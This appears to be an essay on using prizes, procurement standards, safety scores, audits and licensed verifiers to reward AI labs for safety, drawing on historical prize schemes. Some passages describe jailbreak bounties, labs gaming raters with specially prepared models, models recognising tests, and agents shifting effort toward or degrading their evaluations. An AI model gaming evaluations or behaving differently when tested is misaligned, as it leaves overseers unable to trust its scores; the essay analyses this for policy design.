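In the early 1990s, American electric utilities wanted their customers to use less power, but few people would pay more for an efficient refrigerator. Manufacturers also had to stop using CFCs by 1996 because they damage the ozone layer, and the substitutes cooled less efficiently. Twenty-four utilities formed the Super Efficient Refrigerator Program in 1991 and pledged about $30 million to a single winner. They called the prize a "golden carrot", as an alternative to the stick of regulation.

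The winning refrigerator had to be free of CFCs and use at least 25 percent less energy than the 1993 federal standard allowed. Only companies that had made at least 100,000 refrigerators a year for four years could enter, and each had to submit a design and a sales plan. Fourteen manufacturers bid. Whirlpool and Frigidaire reached the final and built prototypes. Whirlpool won in June 1993 with a model that used about 30 percent less energy than the standard allowed.

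The Los Angeles Times' *A Cool $30 Million* reported that the utilities paid Whirlpool about $120 for each refrigerator it sold, so it had to sell 250,000 by July 1997 to collect the full $30 million prize. Because payment depended on sales, a company could not win the money with a prototype that nobody wanted. To prove its sales, Whirlpool charged shops slightly more for each refrigerator and refunded the difference once they had reported who bought it and where.

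Sales reportedly fell 30 to 35 percent short of the target, and Whirlpool stopped production before the deadline. At $120 in prize money per refrigerator, those sales would have earned it about $20 million. Energy prices had fallen, and buyers cared a lot about the refrigerator's price. *Market Transformation*, an evaluation by Lee and Conger at a US government laboratory, estimated that the model would make up about 30 percent of sales in its category if it cost no more than its competitors, and that every extra $100 would cut that share by about 10 percentage points. Some dealers said it cost $150 to $400 more than a comparable refrigerator. Whirlpool also sold a nearly identical model in the rest of the country, but according to BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators*, it gave up on nationwide sales because demand was poor.

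The contest may have influenced other manufacturers. Frigidaire used some of its contest designs in its ordinary products. In mid-1993, no major manufacturer sold a refrigerator that met the contest's energy target, but by January 1996 more than 75 CFC-free models on the market met it. Lee and Conger were cautious about crediting the contest, because manufacturers were already preparing for the CFC ban. In the one size and style they examined, average efficiency improved by about 5 percent a year both before the 1993 standard and after the contest began.

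The contest's most lasting effect may have been on the law. From July 2001, a federal standard required the most common types of refrigerator to use about 30 percent less energy than the 1993 standard allowed, according to BuildingGreen's *New Refrigerator Standards* (1997). Whirlpool's winning model had achieved roughly that saving eight years earlier. One participant in the negotiations told evaluators that people had cited the model as proof that a CFC-free refrigerator could be efficient at a reasonable cost.

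The manufacturers' trade association had lobbied successfully to delay the standard from 1998 to 2001, and Whirlpool reportedly left the association in protest. Whirlpool argued that regulation was necessary because "consumers have historically shown a disinclination to pay more" for greener products. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Wasting Energy on Appliances*, which opposed the standard, quoted this as evidence that large manufacturers would benefit at their customers' expense. Whirlpool did stand to gain, since it already had the technology and some rivals would have to catch up. An AI lab that had already paid for an expensive safeguard would have a similar reason to support a law requiring it.

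### Medals for farm machinery

The refrigerator contest happened only once, so nobody knows what manufacturers would have done without it. Rethink Priorities, a research group, reviewed the evidence on prizes offered in advance and found only one study that established a causal effect on patents. In that study, Brunt and colleagues examined the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards.

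The society's engineers tested entries by measuring how hard a horse had to pull each plough and by trying reaping machines on working farms. If no entry was good enough, the society withheld the prize. In 1877 it refused to award a gold medal for a machine that tied cut corn into sheaves, then gave the medal a year later to an improved machine from the American inventor Cyrus McCormick.

From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed timetable. This kept it from offering more prizes in fields where inventors were already making progress, which would have made the prizes look more effective than they were. In the 2011 draft of their study, Brunt and colleagues estimated that one more medal in a category during those years increased patents there by about 8 percent, while doubling the prize money increased them by less than 1 percent. They found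 no significant effect on patents over the whole century.

Some of the extra patents may have come from inventors who would otherwise have worked on something else. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded in the draft that this could not explain the increase, but in the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they accept that it explains part of the increase.

The cash prizes were small, averaging about a third of the price of one winning machine. Winners could make more money by advertising the award to farmers, much as carmakers advertise a Top Safety Pick. But farmers themselves benefited from a better reaper, so a medal for protecting people other than the buyer would probably attract fewer buyers.

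### A promise to buy vaccines

Sponsors can also attract companies by guaranteeing them customers. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies had been reluctant to build factories to supply these countries, because once a factory exists, buyers can insist on a price too low to repay the cost of building it.

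Under the scheme that Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) describe in *Advance Market Commitments*, a company had to supply an agreed number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion as an extra payment on its early doses. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the projected need of 200 million, would get 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million.

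By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, report an estimate that the vaccine had saved the lives of 700,000 children. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many of those children would have been vaccinated without the scheme. They make a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine.

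The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other companies were already developing theirs, so the money did little to speed up research. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the money but still didn't make enough vaccine, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed its introduction in 23 countries.

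Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted a lower price. But they calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk of the companies refusing. Offering too little could have led to many more deaths.

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design for such a commitment depends on how close the product is to completion. A similar commitment for AI would be easiest to write for a safeguard that engineers already know how to build but labs don't think is worth the cost. It would be much harder to write for a model that never deceives its developers, because nobody can yet test for that reliably.

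### Who enters AI safety contests

Sponsors of AI safety prizes have mostly paid for research about models. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 was for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) lists prizes of $5,000, $20,000 and $100,000, worth up to $250,000 in total. Eleven tasks won, all of them third prizes of $5,000. One task was to give a famous phrase an unusual ending, and larger models were more likely to recite the original.

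*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) then tested even larger models and found that performance recovered on six of the eleven tasks. The contest had found real weaknesses for very little money, but labs could overcome some of them just by building the larger models they already planned.

SafeBench, a competition the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran from 2024 to 2025, awarded prizes for new safety benchmarks. It attracted nearly 100 entries and divided $250,000 among eight winners, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. One $50,000 first prize went to AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents can keep working safely under attack. *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) reports that the company Invariant Labs developed AgentDojo with the university ETH Zurich. Another first prize went to Cybench, a Stanford team's test of hacking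 ability. A high Cybench score can show that a model is becoming dangerous, so it shouldn't earn a lab safety points.

Other contests pay people to attack models. In a challenge run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, the ten leading contestants earned about $54,000 in total, and the highest earner received $9,262. In 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. One contestant, ndurner, wrote in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest drew more than 600 entries. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon gave each university team in its 2025 contest $250,000 in sponsorship to attack or defend AI coding models, and penalised defenders that blocked too many harmless requests.

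Labs also pay bounties for jailbreaks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat a new set of filters, and paid four successful participants $55,000 in total. Later that year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biological safeguards. These programmes let a lab fix a flaw before someone exploits it, but the lab decides which flaws qualify and how serious they are.

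Most competitors in these contests were academics, students and independent researchers. The labs were sponsors, organisers or targets, so none of them could lose a prize to a more careful rival.

Labs could compete on safety by using bounties to show how strong their safeguards are. Suppose a lab offered $1 million for a universal jailbreak and nobody claimed it for a year. Customers would have some evidence that its safeguards were hard to defeat, and a lab with weak safeguards couldn't make the same offer without losing the money. The evidence would be poor if the lab defined a jailbreak too narrowly or banned the best testers. A criminal who found a jailbreak might also prefer to use it rather than claim the bounty.

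### How large would a prize have to be?

A prize gives a lab a financial reason to do extra safety work if

P × Δq > C

P is the prize, Δq is how much the work raises the lab's chance of winning, and C is what the work costs the lab, including sales lost through delay. Suppose a precaution that delays a release would cost a lab $300 million and raise its chance of winning a prize from 10 to 40 percent. The prize would have to exceed $1 billion for the expected gain to exceed the cost, because 30 percent of $1 billion is $300 million.

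The table shows what that 30-point improvement would be worth if the purse matched those of earlier schemes. It also compares each purse with the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its November 2026 IPO, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

| Scheme | Purse | Value of a 30-point better chance | Purse as a share of $81 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
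| SafeBench | $250,000 | $75,000 | 0.0003% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss contest | $500,000 | $150,000 | 0.0006% |
| Refrigerator contest | $30 million | $9 million | 0.04% |
| Vaccine commitment | $1.5 billion | $450 million | 1.9% |

Only the vaccine commitment would be large enough to pay for the $300 million precaution. The share sale gives an idea of how much money is available to a leading lab, but it isn't a cost of being careful, since investors received part of the company in return. A sponsor would only have to cover the cost of the particular precaution. In Gan's model, the reward for winning the race is half of the industry's final value. A prize of a few hundred thousand dollars might persuade a lab to publish a test it had already built, but not to delay a major release.

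A single prize also becomes less attractive as more labs compete for it. If six equally capable labs each had to spend $300 million to enter, each would have a one-in-six chance of winning, so the prize would have to exceed $1.8 billion to give all six a reason to try. Refrigerator manufacturers disliked the winner-takes-all rule, and Lee and Conger suggested rewarding every product that met a set standard. A sponsor could offer slightly more than $300 million to each lab that met the standard. If all six succeeded, the total would still be about $1.8 billion, but no lab would risk doing the work and getting nothing. Labs would also have less reason than in a ranking to hide useful safety techniques from each other.

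An award that attracted customers could be worth more to a lab than the prize money. If an award raised Anthropic's revenue by 1 percent from its February 2026 level, it would bring in about $140 million a year, or 560 times SafeBench's total prize money. If the award were for external safety, the extra sales would probably have to come from governments and their contractors.

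## Designing a safety score that is costly to game

Sponsors that pay every lab for meeting a standard, and governments that refuse to buy from labs below a minimum score, get only what the standard or score measures. Much of a lab's safety work is hard to measure, and if a rater ignores this, attaching more money to its score can make labs less safe.

### When a bigger reward lowers safety

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

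Their model treats a worker's attention as a single resource divided between tasks. A homeowner can easily measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without attention to detail, and an hour of either task is equally hard for the builder. The best bonus for finishing on time is then zero, because any bonus would draw all the builder's effort into speed. A fixed fee still produces some careful work, since the model assumes that people will do a certain amount without a bonus.

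An AI lab faces a similar choice between blocking known jailbreaks, which raters can measure, and looking for dangers that nobody has written a test for. Let m and u be the number of staff on the measured and unmeasured work, in tens. Suppose ten people on either task are worth $3 million a year to the lab even without a score, and buyers add $a million for every ten people on the measured task. The lab chooses m and u to maximise

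(3 + a)m + 3u − ½(m² + u² + mu)

The last part is the cost of the staff. It includes mu because both tasks draw on the same scarce researchers, so hiring for one makes the other more expensive. The lab hires until one more person on either task would cost as much as they bring in:

m + u/2 = 3 + a

u + m/2 = 3

The solution is m = 2 + 4a/3 and u = 2 − 2a/3. Suppose also that the public's safety depends on m × u, because good work on one task achieves little if the lab neglects the other.

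| Reward (a) | Staff on measured work | Staff on unmeasured work | Safety (no reward = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 15 | 112.5 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.25 | 50 | 5 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A small reward improves safety, but safety falls once the reward exceeds $0.75 million. The lab's score and total safety staff keep rising, so a buyer who looked only at those figures would think the reward was working.

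The result depends on how the two tasks combine. If they protected against separate dangers, so that safety was m + u, a larger reward would always help. If safety were instead a weighted sum, a larger reward would backfire again when unmeasured work mattered more than twice as much as measured work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, or restricting the activities that compete for a worker's attention. A buyer could require the lab to keep 20 people on unmeasured work. In the example, a reward of $3 million would lead the lab to put 50 people on measured work and raise safety to 250. But a rater can count those 20 people more easily than it can judge their work, and the lab might assign its weakest researchers to the unmeasured work.

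Measuring more of the work also helps, as long as the measurements stay reliable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that shift effort toward whatever their evaluators check. It conjectures that sufficiently capable agents could also degrade the evaluation itself. Adding more tests of the same kind would then help less.

### Average, minimum or separate pass marks

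A rater that measures several dangers has to decide how to combine the scores. It should first drop any test that mostly tracks general capability, because including it would reward safetywashing. It should also drop any test that rewards labs for merely shifting danger onto other people, as extra weight in a car protects its occupants but endangers people in other cars. Suppose three tests remain. Lab A scores 90, 90 and 40, and Lab B scores 70 on each.

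| Way of combining the scores | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 73.3 | 70 |
| Minimum | 40 | 70 |

Lab A ranks first by average score despite its poor protection against the third danger. That matters if an attacker can choose which weakness to exploit.

The choice between the average and the minimum also affects what each lab improves next. Suppose raising a score by one point costs $1 million for the first danger, $2 million for the second and $5 million for the third, and each lab has $10 million to spend. Under the average, both labs would buy ten points on the first danger, because those are the cheapest. Lab A would then score 100, 90 and 40, with no improvement on its worst problem. Under the minimum, Lab A would spend everything on the third danger, raising that score to 42. Lab B would have to improve all three scores together, at $8 million a point, and would reach about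 71.

A minimum is more vulnerable to bad luck. If random error moves each of Lab B's scores up or down by 5 with equal probability, its lowest score will average only 66.25. Lab A's will still average 40, because its weakest result is so far below the others. A rater who used a minimum would also have to justify treating a 70 for biological weapons as being as good as a 70 for hacking.

Setting a separate pass mark for each danger avoids having to put them on a common scale. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes this so that high accuracy can't make up for weak human control. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a simple version that China already has. Under a Chinese technical standard, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer, so a model that refuses everything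 fails. But developers have to assemble the question banks themselves, so they can choose easy questions.

A rater can publish the underlying scores alongside a coarse grade, as with cars, so that labs still have a reason to exceed the pass mark.

### A pass mark that rises with capability

A more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail, so a fixed pass mark permits more harm with each generation. Let K be the harm a model would cause without safeguards, and let the score s be the percentage of that harm the safeguards prevent. The remaining harm is K(1 − s/100). To keep it below a limit T, a rater would require

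s ≥ 100(1 − T/K)

If T is 20 and K is 100, the model needs a score of 80. When K doubles to 200, it needs 90, and when K doubles again it needs 95.

A ranking cannot enforce such a limit. In this example, three labs release new models that are twice as dangerous without safeguards as their old ones:

| | Old score | Harm remaining | New score | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab X | 85 | 15 | 88 | 24 |
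| Lab Y | 80 | 20 | 84 | 32 |
| Lab Z | 75 | 25 | 79 | 42 |

Every lab's score has improved and the ranking hasn't changed, but all three labs now exceed the limit of 20. Lab X could still advertise itself as the safest.

Nobody can measure K precisely, especially for catastrophes. A rater could use broad capability levels instead, with a stricter pass mark at each higher level. Labs would then benefit from making a model look less capable than it is, so the rater would have to run the capability tests itself and try hard to bring out the model's full ability.

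### What it takes to deter cheating

A lab might give the rater a specially prepared model that is more cautious than the one it sells. Suppose cheating gains the lab G, the rater catches it with probability p, and the penalty is F. If the lab keeps its gain even when caught, honesty pays when

pF > G

If the lab loses the gain when caught, it expects to make (1 − p)G − pF from cheating, so honesty pays when

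p(F + G) > G

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition that also allows for the cost of preparing an honest or a misleading report.

The chance of detection depends on how much an auditor checks and how well. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80 percent of the faults in those it inspects. Its chance of catching any given fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent. Over three yearly audits the chance rises to 68.6 percent, provided the audits are independent. Repeating the audit won't help if the auditor's method can't detect a particular trick.

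Suppose the lab saves $300 million by cheating and would keep the money even if caught. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to exceed about $940 million with a 32 percent chance of detection, or about $440 million with three audits. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only cheating worth less than $320,000 at the 32 percent rate. Losing a large contract could be a much stronger deterrent.

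Raising the fine for cheating may achieve less than expected if the auditor decides how often to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties". Suppose a check costs the auditor $1 million, always exposes cheating, and earns the auditor $10 million if the lab has cheated. The auditor then profits from checking only if more than 10 percent of labs cheat. Above that rate the auditor checks every lab, so labs stop cheating, but once the rate falls below 10 percent the auditor stops checking and cheating becomes attractive again. In equilibrium, 10 percent of labs cheat whatever the fine, and a larger fine only makes the auditor check less often. A rater can avoid this by committing in advance to a fixed number of checks.

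### Hidden tests, and how to check them

Some raters, such as Gray Swan, already keep their questions private so that they don't end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into the training data of about half of 31 models. But to test a closed model, a rater normally has to send its questions to the lab, because the lab won't hand over a valuable model for the rater to run elsewhere.

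Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, tried to solve this with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The chips also sign a digital fingerprint of the software they are running. After both sides check the fingerprint, the lab sends in its model and the rater sends in its questions over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases only the overall results, and shuts down. The method requires less than 5 percent more computing.

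Researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, in what they believe was the first such test of a company's private model on another organisation's secret questions. Raters still have to trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to collude. Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner in this pilot, so an independent host would be more reassuring. Someone also has to confirm that the lab sells the same model it submitted. Hidden questions don't prevent evaluation awareness either, since a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions.

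Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell why a score changed, as *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out, and it doesn't prevent the kind of selective publishing seen on Arena.

Hidden questions may also measure something slightly different from the public ones. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers and 13 benchmarks. They compared each benchmark's scores with how well the models served the customers who most needed the skills it covered. Hiding the tests narrowed the gap between the two on ten benchmarks but widened it on three. On a clinical benchmark, for example, the hidden version weighted reasoning more and medical knowledge less, which inflated the scores of models that were better at reasoning. Dave and colleagues chose the differences between the hidden and public versions themselves, and they say the simulation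 does not predict any real market. Still, the result is a good reason for raters to check that their hidden and public questions test the same things.

Raters can let outsiders inspect the method without seeing the questions. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) publishes the program that generates its hidden problems but keeps secret the random number that determines which problems appear. This suits electrical engineering, where software can calculate the right answer. It would be harder to generate realistic tests of deception this way.

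*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes replacing a fixed share of the questions in every round. A rater with 1,000 questions that replaced the oldest 250 each time would retire any leaked question within four rounds. The raters would also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers beforehand, so they couldn't secretly change either after seeing the results. Someone would have to keep writing good new questions, and scores from different rounds would be harder to compare, though the 750 questions shared by consecutive rounds would make comparing those rounds easier.

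### Tightening the standard, and checking it against incidents

New questions stop labs from memorising the answers, but they don't make an easy test harder. A rater can do that by announcing several years of increases in the pass mark in advance, for instance from 80 to 85 and then 90. Labs could then plan for the increases, and the rater would have less room to delay them under pressure. Fixed dates also work better than raising the mark whenever labs do well, which would give a lab a reason to hold back this year to keep next year's test easy. But the rater has to guess how fast labs can improve, and might set a mark that nobody can reach or that everyone passed long ago.

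Incident records can show whether a better score means less harm. If highly rated models cause as many incidents per million tasks as poorly rated ones, the rater should change the test. This comparison needs a lot of data. Suppose one model causes one incident per million tasks and another causes two. After 10 million tasks each, they would have about 10 and 20 incidents, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. After 100 million tasks each, they would have about 100 and 200, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

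A lab that looks carefully for incidents will find more of them, so penalising labs for the number they report would discourage them from looking. Raters could examine a random sample of each lab's records instead, but that would be expensive and could expose users' private conversations. Incident counts are also a poor measure of tail risks.

### Models used only inside the lab

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that testing a lab's public products can't reveal the risks of a model it uses only internally. If a score covers only those products, a lab can protect its score by delaying a release while its own staff and AI agents use the model every day. The score should therefore cover any model above a certain capability, from the time the lab starts using it.

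A rater also needs a way to find models that a lab hasn't declared. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests compute accounting, which means comparing a lab's total computing power with the uses it reports. If declared projects explain only 90 percent of the total, auditors can ask about the rest. They could also reward whistleblowers and assume the worst when a lab refuses access without a good reason.

Compute accounting is technically difficult, and auditors who do less thorough audits would have to trust the lab's figures. The accounting also gives auditors commercial secrets, which they might accidentally pass on to rivals. The public might have to accept a summary that leaves out most of the evidence.

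### Regulatory markets

A private rater can't force a lab to reveal its internal models. Hadfield and Clark (who works at Anthropic) propose giving private bodies this power through "regulatory markets". A government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency. They couldn't lower their standards to win customers, because the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

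In one example, the government wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. An expert panel licenses companies to attack the models to find weaknesses. The panel starts with a general requirement that the companies' tests justify "high confidence" in a model's resistance, then makes the requirement more specific as the experts learn more.

One objection is that companies would hire the most lenient regulator, as bond issuers hired lenient rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark discuss that failure and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX after American regulators relied heavily on the company to certify its own work. They reply that rating agencies had no formal government oversight before 2008, and that the aviation regulator's oversight was badly underfunded. A government that properly funded its checks could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000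 AI companies.

That reply is weaker for the leading labs. There are only about six of them, so the government would have as many regulators to supervise as labs. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three developers would struggle to support competing regulators. The government would also have trouble measuring whether a regulator had reduced the risk of a catastrophe that had never happened.

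How governments pay regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulators that choose how well to test and labs that see that choice before deciding how safely to behave. In the illustration below, a government pays $5 million, and good testing costs a regulator $2 million more than poor testing. Labs behave safely only under a regulator that tests well, and one that tests poorly catches nobody.

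| When the government pays | Good regulator's gain | Poor regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $3 million | $5 million |
| Only for catching an unsafe lab | −$2 million | $0 |
| Unless the regulator missed an unsafe lab | $3 million | $0 |

Paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior fails because a good regulator deters that behavior and so earns less. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found. The Gujarat experiment gave auditors a similar incentive by paying more for accurate readings. But the government has to find what the regulators missed, so it needs some technical expertise of its own.

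### Licensed verifiers

American lawmakers have begun to adopt parts of this idea. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that promotes the model, describes competing "independent verification organizations" that the government would license. AI companies could choose to have these organizations check their systems against government standards, and would receive a trusted mark and "legal clarity" in return.

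In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating verifiers, and the other creates a register of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits that law covers. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

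In July, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary material (DLA Piper, 2026). In Congress, a draft bill from June would have a federal agency license verifiers for the most advanced models. A verifier would alert the US attorney general if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat (Fathom).

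The legal benefits could undermine the verifiers' accuracy. If a mark helps a lab defend itself in court, the lab will pay for it even if nobody trusts it, much as banks paid for AAA ratings that lowered their capital requirements. The lab would then prefer whichever verifier scrutinized it least. Supporters can reply that a licensed verifier risks its whole business if it approves an unsafe system, and that the draft bill would make verifiers report problems to people who can take a lab to court.

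The threat of losing a licence is credible only if the licensing agency repeats some of the verifiers' work. Otherwise a verifier is unlikely to lose its licence for overlooking a problem, and may lose a customer if it reports one. Requiring audits, as Illinois does, stops careless labs from opting out, but labs still choose their auditors. The agency could assign auditors instead.

### Four levels of assurance

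*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit, so that people don't confuse a three-week test of a public model with a year-long audit inside the company.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of tests and the company's own statements | Deliberate concealment, or undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Evidence the auditor gathers directly over several months | Sophisticated fraud, or undisclosed models | $1 million or more |
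| 3 | Access to all the company's activities, with monitoring over several years | Very sophisticated deception, or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most capable systems. But the audits that could catch a determined cheat are not available yet. In January 2026, the proposal described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible. A lab could pass at level 1 and advertise that it had been audited without naming the level, leaving customers to assume that the auditors had checked for deception.

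But the levels make this easier to spot, because a buyer can ask which one the lab passed and what the auditor took on trust. Lower levels also help against ordinary carelessness. A level 2 auditor can find that a lab ignored its own release rules or reported only its best test results, even if it would miss an elaborate fraud.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since even several million dollars a year is tiny compared with a leading lab's revenue. Labs may object more to the access, because a level 3 auditor could examine any system or decision, interview all the relevant staff and read internal messages about safety. Someone other than the lab would also have to pay for the audit. OpenAI's pilots with outside assessors meet the payment condition in at least one case, but they give assessors far less access than level 3 requires.
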